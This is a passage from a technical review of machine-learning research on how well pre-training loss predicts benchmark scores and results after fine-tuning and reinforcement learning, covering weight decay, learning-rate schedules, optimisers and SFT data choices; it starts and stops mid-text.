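where L is the loss on held-out web text and ε, k and γ are constants. According to this formula, a given reduction in loss improves the average more when the loss is already low. They fitted it to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion, which took 20 times as much computation to train.

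Their 17 tasks were a favourable selection from 46. They kept only those on which a model with 154 million parameters could beat chance by at least ten points, which leaves out any task that only larger models can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. A formula that forecasts the average score well can still be of little use for a particular task.

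Bhagia and colleagues made their forecasts in two steps. They first predicted a model's loss on the correct answers to a task from its size and amount of training text. They then converted this task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which starts at chance when the loss is high and levels off as it approaches zero:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

They fitted both steps to 16 small models, then forecast the accuracy of two large models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models took about 1% of the computation used for the large ones. The forecasts for both large models were within two points of the true accuracy on four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

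Much of the error came from predicting task loss, before Bhagia and colleagues converted it to accuracy. The predicted task losses were off by 5.2% and 6.6% on average for the two large models. When they used the true task losses instead, the predicted accuracies were off by 3.7% and 3.5%. So task loss predicted accuracy fairly well, and a researcher who has already trained a model and measured its task loss avoids the error from predicting that loss.

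The best loss for forecasting scores depended on the task. For the larger model's MMLU score, the forecast error was 0.7% with task loss and 5.0% with loss on C4, a collection of general web text. For the smaller model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the error was 16.9% with task loss and 1.4% with C4 loss.

Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU from small models partly because they compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer, instead of asking for the letter of the right one. They note that models need several billion parameters before they can answer by letter. The threshold that Du and colleagues found for exams may therefore depend partly on the question format, although this wouldn't explain the similar threshold for GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

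### Changing the architecture or the data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some of Mamba, a type of model that reads text with a running memory instead of a transformer's attention. They compared Mamba and Llama models of about 420 million parameters after the same amount of training:

| Training text | Loss on held-out text of the same kind, both models | Average task loss, Mamba | Average task loss, Llama |
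|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Swapping the architecture changed the average task loss by at most 0.16, while swapping the training text changed it by up to 0.87. Architecture made a larger difference on some individual tasks. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama had the same pre-training loss, but on easy science questions Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

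The losses in the second column were measured on different texts, so the model with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best. Scoring all the models on the same text makes their losses comparable, but models with similar losses can still differ on individual tasks. On FineWeb-Edu text, the Mamba trained on The Pile had a loss of 3.32 and the one trained on C4 had 3.31. Their average task losses were also close, but the Pile model had a lower loss on MMLU (4.51 against 5.04) and the C4 model had a lower loss on HellaSwag (2.94 against 3.23).

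The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational questions to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on computer code.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report all their task results as losses on the correct answers, not accuracies. A model can lower its loss on a task without answering more questions correctly. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss there kept falling as their formula predicted. They also mention a training method that may be an exception to their findings. It starts with a shallow model and adds layers during training, and it changes how loss translates into accuracy.

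Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to compare model designs by loss alone. They also show that such comparisons need careful tuning. They found an accurate relation between model size and loss when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each size, but no usable one with only 4 or 16. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, so one small model may have a lower loss than another only because its settings were better.

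Other researchers have looked for better predictors than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts future accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and from earlier accuracies, which avoids assuming that one average can predict every task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes forecasts from task-specific measures, which can still be informative after the pre-training loss no longer is. The problem also occurs in chemical language models. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), the loss fell steadily as models and data sets grew, but it failed to predict results on some tasks.

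Researchers have also tried to predict accuracy without using loss. Bhagia and colleagues used only model size and amount of text, and their predictions were wrong by more than 30 points on average. But according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a simple formula based on computation works well if the number of training tokens per parameter stays the same. The paper also covers success rates over repeated attempts, which depend on a model's coverage.

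### Very deep networks

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports two cases in which loss predicted task success poorly, although the models had the same training data and number of parameters. The paper tests Keel, a design for very deep transformers. Transformers normalise their internal signals, which means rescaling them to a standard size. In the usual design, Pre-LN, each layer normalises its input, but a shortcut carries the original signal past the layer unchanged. Keel also normalises the sum of the shortcut and the layer's output. It gives the shortcut a large weight so that the training signal doesn't fade across hundreds of layers.

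Chen and Wei trained a Keel model and a Pre-LN model, each with 3 billion parameters and 512 layers, on the same 250 billion tokens. At the lowest of three learning rates, Keel ended with a slightly higher training loss but a better average score on 14 benchmarks, 50.5 against 49.5.

Four multiple-choice tests account for this lead. Keel scored 2.3 to 4.6 points higher on MMLU, C-Eval, another Chinese exam and a test of common sense. On the other ten benchmarks, it scored 0.2 points lower on average, as its higher loss would suggest. The four tests are unusually sensitive to training settings. Doubling the Pre-LN model's learning rate from 0.003 to 0.006 raised its scores on them by 4.8 to 9.3 points. Each setting was run only once, so Keel's one-point lead could be due to chance.

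In another experiment with less training data, Keel had both the lower loss and the higher average score, 68.2 against 66.7 after 40 billion tokens.

The other mismatch was between two Pre-LN models. A wide model with 128 layers had a clearly lower loss than a narrow one with 512 layers, but their average scores were almost identical, at 52.2 and 52.3. Their strengths differed:

| Benchmark | Wide model, lower loss | Deep model, higher loss |
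|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 35.3 | 38.1 |

The wide model did better on the two tasks that most resemble pre-training, and the deep model did better on exams and mathematics. This comparison is more convincing than the one with Keel because the difference in loss was larger, but the two models also had different learning rates. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Yi Tay and colleagues that agrees with this result, in which a deep, narrow transformer can outperform a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that depth and width made no difference, but they compared far shallower models and measured loss on other texts, not accuracy.

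### A difference of 0.017

Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, compared two optimisers on a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters. They trained one copy with AdamW alone. For the other, they used Muon on one group of weight matrices. Muon adjusts each update to a matrix so that it has roughly equal strength in all directions. After 50 billion tokens, the results were:

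| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 2.9027 | 2.8853 |
| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 27.6% | 25.5% |

Battalov and colleagues conclude that the lower loss brought no advantage on the tasks, and that loss does not predict accuracy in models this small. But a loss difference of only 0.017 should have had little effect. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which used a model of similar size, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to one or two points of accuracy. At that rate, 0.017 would correspond to a gain of between 0.3 and 0.7 points, and the observed gain was 0.3.

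The tests were also too small to detect such a gain. If the errors on the seven tasks are independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 points in the difference between the two averages. The difference in loss is also uncertain, because each optimiser was run with only one seed. In shorter runs, the final loss with AdamW had a standard deviation of 0.010 across two seeds.

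The LAMBADA result is harder to dismiss. The AdamW model was better at predicting the last word of a passage, and its loss on those words was about 0.08 lower, even though its loss on ordinary text was higher. An optimiser can therefore produce a model that is better on average but worse at a particular kind of prediction.

### How large a difference in loss has to be

Nishida and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.6 points in average scores late in pre-training, which allows a rough estimate of how much two models must differ to be ranked reliably. If both models' scores fluctuate this much, a lead of about 1.7 points is twice the standard deviation of the difference between them. At one or two points of accuracy per 0.05 of loss, a lead that large requires a loss difference of 0.04 to 0.09. These figures come from models of very different sizes, so only the order of magnitude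 is meaningful.

A difference in loss this large is good evidence that the model with the lower loss will have a better average score, if the models were trained on the same data, have a similar architecture and shape, and were tuned equally carefully. These conditions usually hold when a developer enlarges a model or trains it for longer. To predict which model will do better on a single task, the developer also needs evidence that scores on that task improve as loss falls and that the models already do better than guessing. If the training data differ, or one model is much deeper than the other, the model with the lower loss can score worse even when the difference in loss is large.

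## Pre-training choices that raise the loss and improve the fine-tuned model

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it, so the pre-training loss matters to them mainly as a predictor of the fine-tuned model's quality. They still choose most pre-training settings by that loss. Several 2026 studies varied one setting, kept the training text and architecture the same, and measured every model's loss on the same held-out text. In some of these comparisons, the model with the higher loss was better after fine-tuning.

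### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. In AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, a step changes a parameter θ by

θ ← θ − η·u − η·λ·θ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The update u is a running average of the parameter's gradients divided by their typical size, so that all parameters move at similar speeds. With η = 0.0004 and the common choice λ = 0.1, a parameter with no gradient would lose half its value in about 17,000 steps. With λ = 1.0, it would take about 1,700.

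In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with different weight decays and fine-tuned each on twelve tasks. Six tasks required written reasoning about subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers pre-trained some models on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and others on 140.

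| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest held-out loss | Weight decay with the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first four rows, raising the weight decay above 0.1 improved both the loss and the fine-tuned model. A developer who chose the weight decay with the lowest loss would have raised it, but not far enough in three of the four cases. Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model, too few values to reveal a gap between the best setting for the loss and the best setting for the fine-tuned model.

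The last row is a real reversal. The held-out losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 for weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The gap between the first two is too small to rank those models, but the gap between 0.1 and 1.0 is large enough. Before fine-tuning, the loss was a fair guide to average accuracy on five benchmarks, which was 61%, 60% and 56%. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, however, both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better than the model with 0.1. Han and colleagues show the size of these gains only in graphs.

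Han and colleagues tested whether the models with weak weight decay did worse because they needed different fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned four models with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size on two data sets, and also varied the pre-training learning rate. Stronger weight decay in pre-training led to better fine-tuned models in all these checks. But the checks used OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter, not at 140, where the reversal is clearest. The comparison at 140 also rests on only four pre-trained models, and the one with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project.

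Han and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the benefit. First, fine-tuning may have had less to learn. In a test like the one Liu and colleagues used on artificial languages, a linear classifier could tell the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news article more accurately from the internal features of models with stronger weight decay. Second, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the number of independent directions in the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. They suspect this keeps the model from fitting noise in the pre-training text. Third, the gap between training and held-out loss was smaller with stronger weight decay. They acknowledge that all three are correlations, and that the experiments establish only the effect of weight decay itself.

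The largest model had 4 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the best weight decay for fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training grew longer, so it may fall further in commercial models, which are commonly trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues expect that a much lower loss may sometimes matter more than easier fine-tuning for very large models.

### Training without learning-rate decay

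Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, because smaller steps let the parameters settle and reduce the loss. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. They tested linear decay, cosine decay, and a schedule that kept the rate constant until the last quarter of training and then lowered it. Each decay schedule ended at either zero or a tenth of the peak rate.

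They fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, and averaged the scores on MMLU and two other tests. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to that of a reference model, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The table shows the models without decay and the most relevant of the others:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Held-out loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
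|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Constant | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion | Constant, then down to a tenth | 2.364 | 58.2 | 54.1 |
| 1 billion | Constant, then down to zero | 2.360 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion | Constant | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion | Constant, then down to zero | 2.005 | 67.1 | 53.6 |
| 8 billion | Straight line down to zero | 1.992 | 65.3 | 53.9 |

The constant learning rate gave the highest loss and the best fine-tuned model at both sizes. These models beat the best ones trained with decay by a negligible 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and by 1.1 points at 8 billion. The lead came from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, while models trained with decay had the best MMLU scores. Still, a loss 0.127 higher should have lowered the larger model's score by several points. Even before fine-tuning, that model scored a point higher than the one with the lowest loss.

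Part of the explanation may be that the pre-training loss is measured while the learning rate is still high. A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving around good values, as in the one-parameter model of Block and colleagues, and this movement adds to the loss. The movement fades as the learning rate falls to zero during fine-tuning, so the pre-training loss may understate what the model has learned.

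This explanation also fits an experiment in which Yano and colleagues added mid-training, a further stage on selected high-quality text. The 8-billion-parameter model whose learning rate did not fall until this stage reached the lowest loss, 1.907. The models whose rate had already fallen in pre-training ended at 1.964 or higher, perhaps also because their small steps let them learn less from the new text.

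But the model with the lowest loss was again not the best after fine-tuning. It averaged 42.2 on seven benchmarks, while the model whose learning rate never fell before fine-tuning averaged 44.7. This lead comes entirely from the mathematical problems in GSM8K, where the lowest-loss model scored 34.5 and the other model 54.7. On the other six benchmarks, the lowest-loss model averaged half a point higher. Before fine-tuning, the two models had scored 53.9 and 52.8 on GSM8K, with more worked examples in the prompt than in the later test. So the lowest-loss model may have had as much mathematical ability before fine-tuning but lost more of it.

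The result also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the usual recommendation for its size. Without learning-rate decay, its loss was 0.048 higher and its fine-tuned score was 0.7 points higher. The effect has therefore been observed after much longer training than the weight-decay result, though only in a small model. Yano and colleagues report one score per schedule and do not report how much scores vary between seeds.

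The findings on weight decay and learning-rate decay may overlap. At each step, AdamW shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient, η·λ, so a constant learning rate also keeps the shrinkage strong until the end of pre-training. Neither study separates the two effects.

### Sharpness and forgetting

Yano and colleagues attribute their results to sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the final parameters. Sharpness is low at the flat minima that Liu and colleagues studied. The models with decay were two to three times as sharp as those without it. Across the seven schedules at 1 billion parameters, sharpness and the fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction arises by chance about one time in fourteen.

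In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) explain in more detail how sharpness could do harm. They studied forgetting, the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on conversations, using a range of learning rates, and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks. At the same training loss, the models fine-tuned with higher rates had forgotten more, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the original model.

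Rofin and colleagues trace this to single training steps. When they lengthened a step, the features moved in proportion, but the loss fell by less and less. A simple parabola behaves the same way. If the loss has slope g and curvature c, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

movement = η·g

fall in loss = η·g²·(1 − cη/2)

The movement needed for each unit of progress is therefore 1/(g(1 − cη/2)). With a slope of 1:

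| Learning rate | Curvature | Movement per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.0 |

Multiplying the curvature by five does as much harm as multiplying the learning rate by five. Rofin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned later, sharper checkpoints of one model at a fixed learning rate.

The formula also suggests why learning-rate decay in pre-training would make a model sharper. When the curvature c reaches 2/η, a step no longer lowers the loss, so training at a constant rate can't stay long where the curvature is higher. Decay raises this limit by lowering η. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that, under plain gradient descent, curvature tends to grow until it reaches the limit. Nobody has proved that large language models behave the same way.

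To check, Rofin and colleagues examined checkpoints from five pre-training runs. They estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run. Sharpness also stayed flat during that period, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. For SmolLM3, forgetting in fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

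Their most direct test did not confirm this. They continued pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell during the second half. Sharpness changed in much the same way in both runs, declining slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training text disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, since the model had already trained for 3.8 million steps. They do not claim to have shown that decay causes sharpness.

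Rofin and colleagues also propose that decay explains "catastrophic overtraining", Jacob Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that models with longer pre-training can end up worse after fine-tuning. Some of Yano and colleagues' figures suggest that decay isn't the whole cause. Their 1-billion-parameter model without decay scored lower after fine-tuning when pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens than on 350 billion (38.7 against 43.4 on TruthfulQA, and 34.5 against 35.9 on MMLU). The two runs also differed in batch size and fine-tuning rate, so this is only weak evidence.

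The two papers seem to disagree about which models adapt better. Rofin and colleagues say sharper models learn and forget faster, while Yano and colleagues say flatter models adapt better. But the benchmarks used on the fine-tuned models largely test knowledge and skills from pre-training, so a model that forgets less can appear to adapt better. Rofin and colleagues recorded the loss on held-out fine-tuning data, but they compared models at equal training loss and did not weigh forgetting against performance on the new task. They worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and used the 8-billion-parameter Apertus to measure sharpness.

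### AdamW and Muon

The optimiser is a more basic choice than either setting. AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, while Muon evens out the update to a whole weight matrix. Muon usually reaches a lower pre-training loss with the same compute, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used it or a variant of it. Battalov and colleagues tested Muon on a small model.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage survives fine-tuning. They did nearly 600 pre-training runs, with models of 30 million to 600 million parameters, and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, general instructions and music. They measured each fine-tuned model's loss on new examples of the fine-tuning data and on pre-training text. The loss on pre-training text rises as the model forgets. They judged an optimiser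 better if its models could reach a given fine-tuning loss with less forgetting.

Muon had the lower pre-training loss at every amount of data. It also gave better results after fine-tuning when the models were pre-trained on little data, but AdamW did better when they were pre-trained on enough. On a set of mathematical questions and answers, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. These ratios correspond to similar totals, about 10 billion and 6 billion tokens. Commercial models would all be far past this range if it applied to them, but Li and colleagues tested no models above 600 million parameters.

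Their explanation concerns the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens. They define

margin-to-spread ratio = (score of the correct token − average score of the wrong tokens) / spread of the wrong tokens' scores

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a spread of 3, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means that the correct token is more likely to stay on top when fine-tuning disturbs the scores. In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little pre-training data and AdamW with a lot.

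Li and colleagues proved a related result for a single matrix that stores facts as pairs of random vectors, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. After one training step, the ratio for gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon is approximately

(3π/8) · (1 − 0.9/γ)

where γ is the number of facts per dimension of the vectors. As γ grows, this approaches 1.18, so gradient descent ends up ahead. The approximation passes 1 at about six facts per dimension, although it is reliable only for larger numbers. In simulations, the trend persisted over 10,000 steps. The match with real models is only in direction, and the ratio and the fine-tuning results did not necessarily change sides at the same amount of data.

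Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, asked a different question, which is whether changing optimisers between pre-training and fine-tuning does harm. They pre-trained seven models with 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens each. At every step, the program chose Muon with a fixed probability, from 0 for the first model to 1 for the last, and otherwise AdamW. They fine-tuned each model with the same seven mixtures and three seeds, then split its average score on six benchmarks into parts:

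score = overall average + effect of the pre-training mixture + effect of the fine-tuning mixture + interaction

Using the same optimiser for pre-training and fine-tuning reduced forgetting of the pre-training text but did not improve scores. If matching helped, the interaction would be positive for matched pairs. It was −0.2 points when both stages used AdamW and +0.2 when both used Muon, which is about the size of the variation between seeds.

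Zhao and colleagues also pre-trained two models on eight times as much data:

| Pre-training tokens | Pre-training optimiser | Held-out loss | Score after fine-tuning with AdamW | Score after fine-tuning with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | AdamW | 2.943 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 24 billion | Muon | 2.895 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion | AdamW | 2.801 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion | Muon | 2.738 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

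The last two rows weaken the conclusion that a mismatch does little harm. For the model pre-trained with AdamW, the fine-tuning optimiser made no difference. For the model pre-trained with Muon, switching to AdamW for fine-tuning lowered the score by 2.9 points, while the standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds was at most 0.4. Each optimiser had only one pre-training run, so the difference could still be peculiar to these two models. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six released models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Muon gave slightly higher averages for five of them. But the developers had pre-trained all six with AdamW, so the results don't show what happens to a large model pre-trained with Muon.

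The main questions of the two studies are compatible, since one optimiser could produce better starting models even if switching optimisers carried no penalty. But their results differ on which optimiser is better for pre-training. The models in the last two rows were trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. At that point, the trend Li and colleagues found would favour AdamW, yet the Muon model scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher. Zhao and colleagues also found less forgetting in models pre-trained with Muon, whereas Li and colleagues found more.

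Differences in measurement may explain this conflict. Li and colleagues compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, while Zhao and colleagues compared it at an equal learning rate, which itself affects forgetting. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned on narrow data sets and judged the models by loss, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the broad Tülu 3 collection and benchmark scores. Applying both measures to the same models would settle whether the conflict is real. For readers who care about benchmark scores, Zhao and colleagues' larger models are the more relevant evidence, and among those, the model with the lower pre-training loss was also better after fine-tuning.

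### Writing models trained on reconstructed drafts

Changing the training text can also raise the loss. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model how to write long documents, not just what finished ones look like. They had a language model invent the missing writing process for 1.8 million scientific papers: a request, an overall plan, and some deliberation before every section. They kept the sections word for word.

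They produced three versions of this corpus, using Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters as generators. For each version, they continued pre-training Qwen2.5-7B on 50 billion tokens, three fifths from that version and the rest from FineWeb-Edu. A fourth run used plain papers with FineWeb-Edu, and a fifth used FineWeb-Edu alone. They then fine-tuned all five models in the same way on examples of good writing and, separately, on examples of reasoning. They did not report a reasoning score for the model trained on plain papers.

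| Text for continued pre-training | Training loss | Average writing score | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from the 27B generator | 1.374 | 53.6 | 45.7 |
| Drafts from the 9B generator | 1.416 | 53.5 | 46.7 |
| Plain papers | 1.422 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Drafts from the 4B generator | 1.453 | 54.3 | 46.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu alone | 1.953 | 51.1 | 44.3 |

Of the three kinds of drafts, the 4B drafts had the highest loss and gave the best writing and reasoning scores. GPT-5.5 graded the writing, and two other judge models also ranked the 4B drafts first. But all three judges ranked the model with the lowest loss above the one in the middle, and FineWeb-Edu had by far the highest loss overall and the worst scores. The 27B drafts scored highest on a test of long documents and on one of two tests about the content of research papers, while the 4B drafts scored highest on the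 other. So neither a low nor a high loss reliably indicated good data.

Each model's loss was measured on different text, as with the terminal agents that learned from different teachers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the largest generator wrote more uniform prose, which is easier to predict, while the smallest wrote more conversationally. If the drafts account for the whole difference between 1.374 and 1.453, the loss on them differed by about 0.13 per token. Scoring all five models on the same held-out papers would have been an easy way to get comparable losses, and might have ranked the models differently.

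The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter base model, one mixture of texts and one seed. The 0.9-point gap between the best and worst of the three drafts is therefore less certain than the 1.4 to 2.2 points by which all three beat plain papers.

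## Fine-tuned models judged before and after reinforcement learning

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RL runs are expensive, so developers usually choose a single SFT model to start from. Several studies have found that the model with the best score after SFT, which is the obvious choice, can end up behind others after RL. In one, held-out loss predicted the final result much better than that score did.

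### Why RL needs occasional successes

A common RL method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of answers from the model, rewards the correct ones and computes

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one answer out of 16 is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 3.9, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

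A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%. At 0.1%, it is 1.6%, so nearly all of RL's computation goes to groups that provide no learning signal.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, the reward of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell almost to zero under GRPO and stayed there. When the model went through SFT first, GRPO raised the reward steadily. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure with Llama 3.1 8B, whose sampled answers were so uniformly poor that ranking them gave only noise.

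A model may fail to improve during RL even if it can perform every step of a solution. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints performed every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during RL, and did not improve. A modest amount of SFT on complete combinations produced the first successes, and RL then brought large gains.

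The usual measure of such occasional successes is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with 4 correct answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of only 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

### Better after SFT, worse after RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to test whether scores after SFT predict scores after RL. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on worked mathematical solutions, then applied GRPO. They ran RL at least four times for each SFT recipe and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Each RL run took up to five days, and the whole project used more than a million GPU hours. They report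 the best result among the runs and checkpoints for each recipe, which somewhat inflates the final scores.

Repeating examples could make the score after SFT misleading. Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept rising beyond two epochs, but its accuracy after RL did not. In one comparison using Llama, SFT on varied examples without repetition gave a score 5% lower than SFT on repeated examples, but the score after RL was 5.94% higher. But for the same amount of computation, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

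Training on short solutions had a similar effect. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. But models trained only on the shortest solutions scored lower after RL than models trained on solutions of varied length. Qwen3 was the most extreme case. Every SFT recipe raised its score substantially, but with several of them, the model ended up worse after RL than it did with RL alone.

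Kang and colleagues then tested whether measurements taken after SFT could predict scores after RL. The table shows rank correlations between the predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT models | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data, epochs | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data, epochs | Mistral-12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
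| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | 12 | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT predicted performance after reinforcement learning fairly well, but the other two measures predicted it better. The last two rows omit held-out loss because each model was trained on different examples, and Kang and colleagues had no held-out set for comparing them fairly.

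As SFT continued on the same examples, accuracy kept improving while held-out loss eventually rose steeply, and the models with the raised loss gained less from RL. The experiments show this even though one sentence in the paper's introduction could suggest that a late rise in held-out loss goes with larger gains. The paper advises discarding models that have both lower accuracy and higher loss.

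A likely reason is that repeated training concentrates probability on the solutions in the training set. The model then answers more questions correctly on the first attempt but assigns less probability to other valid solutions. Held-out examples contain such solutions, so held-out loss rises. An accuracy score doesn't show this drop in probability because it depends only on what the model writes most often.

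The loss result comes from 26 SFT models, all trained for mathematics, and is less precise for Mistral than the correlations suggest. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to five of the ten Mistral models and predicted the final scores of the other five. Held-out loss accounted for 79% of the variation in those scores, with a standard error of 26 points, while accuracy accounted for 29%, with a standard error of 38 points. The team left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were too close together.

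### Weighting a token by what comes after it

If ordinary SFT can produce poor starting points for RL, a different loss might produce better ones. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a reweighted loss called PEAR. They reason that SFT teaches the student to follow a teacher's solutions, but in RL the student writes its own. If the student would almost never continue as the teacher did after a certain step, they argue, learning that step is of little use.

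PEAR first computes a ratio for every token of the teacher's solution:

r = student's probability of the token / teacher's probability of the token

The weight of token t in a solution of T tokens is the product of the ratios of all later tokens, with a small discount for distance:

weight = γ^(T−t) · r(t+1) · r(t+2) · … · r(T), with γ = 0.999

The program treats this weight as a constant and multiplies the token's ordinary loss by it. The weight does not depend on the token's own probability, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning uses that probability as the weight.

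Here are the last three tokens of an invented solution:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Ratio | Weight | Weight with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
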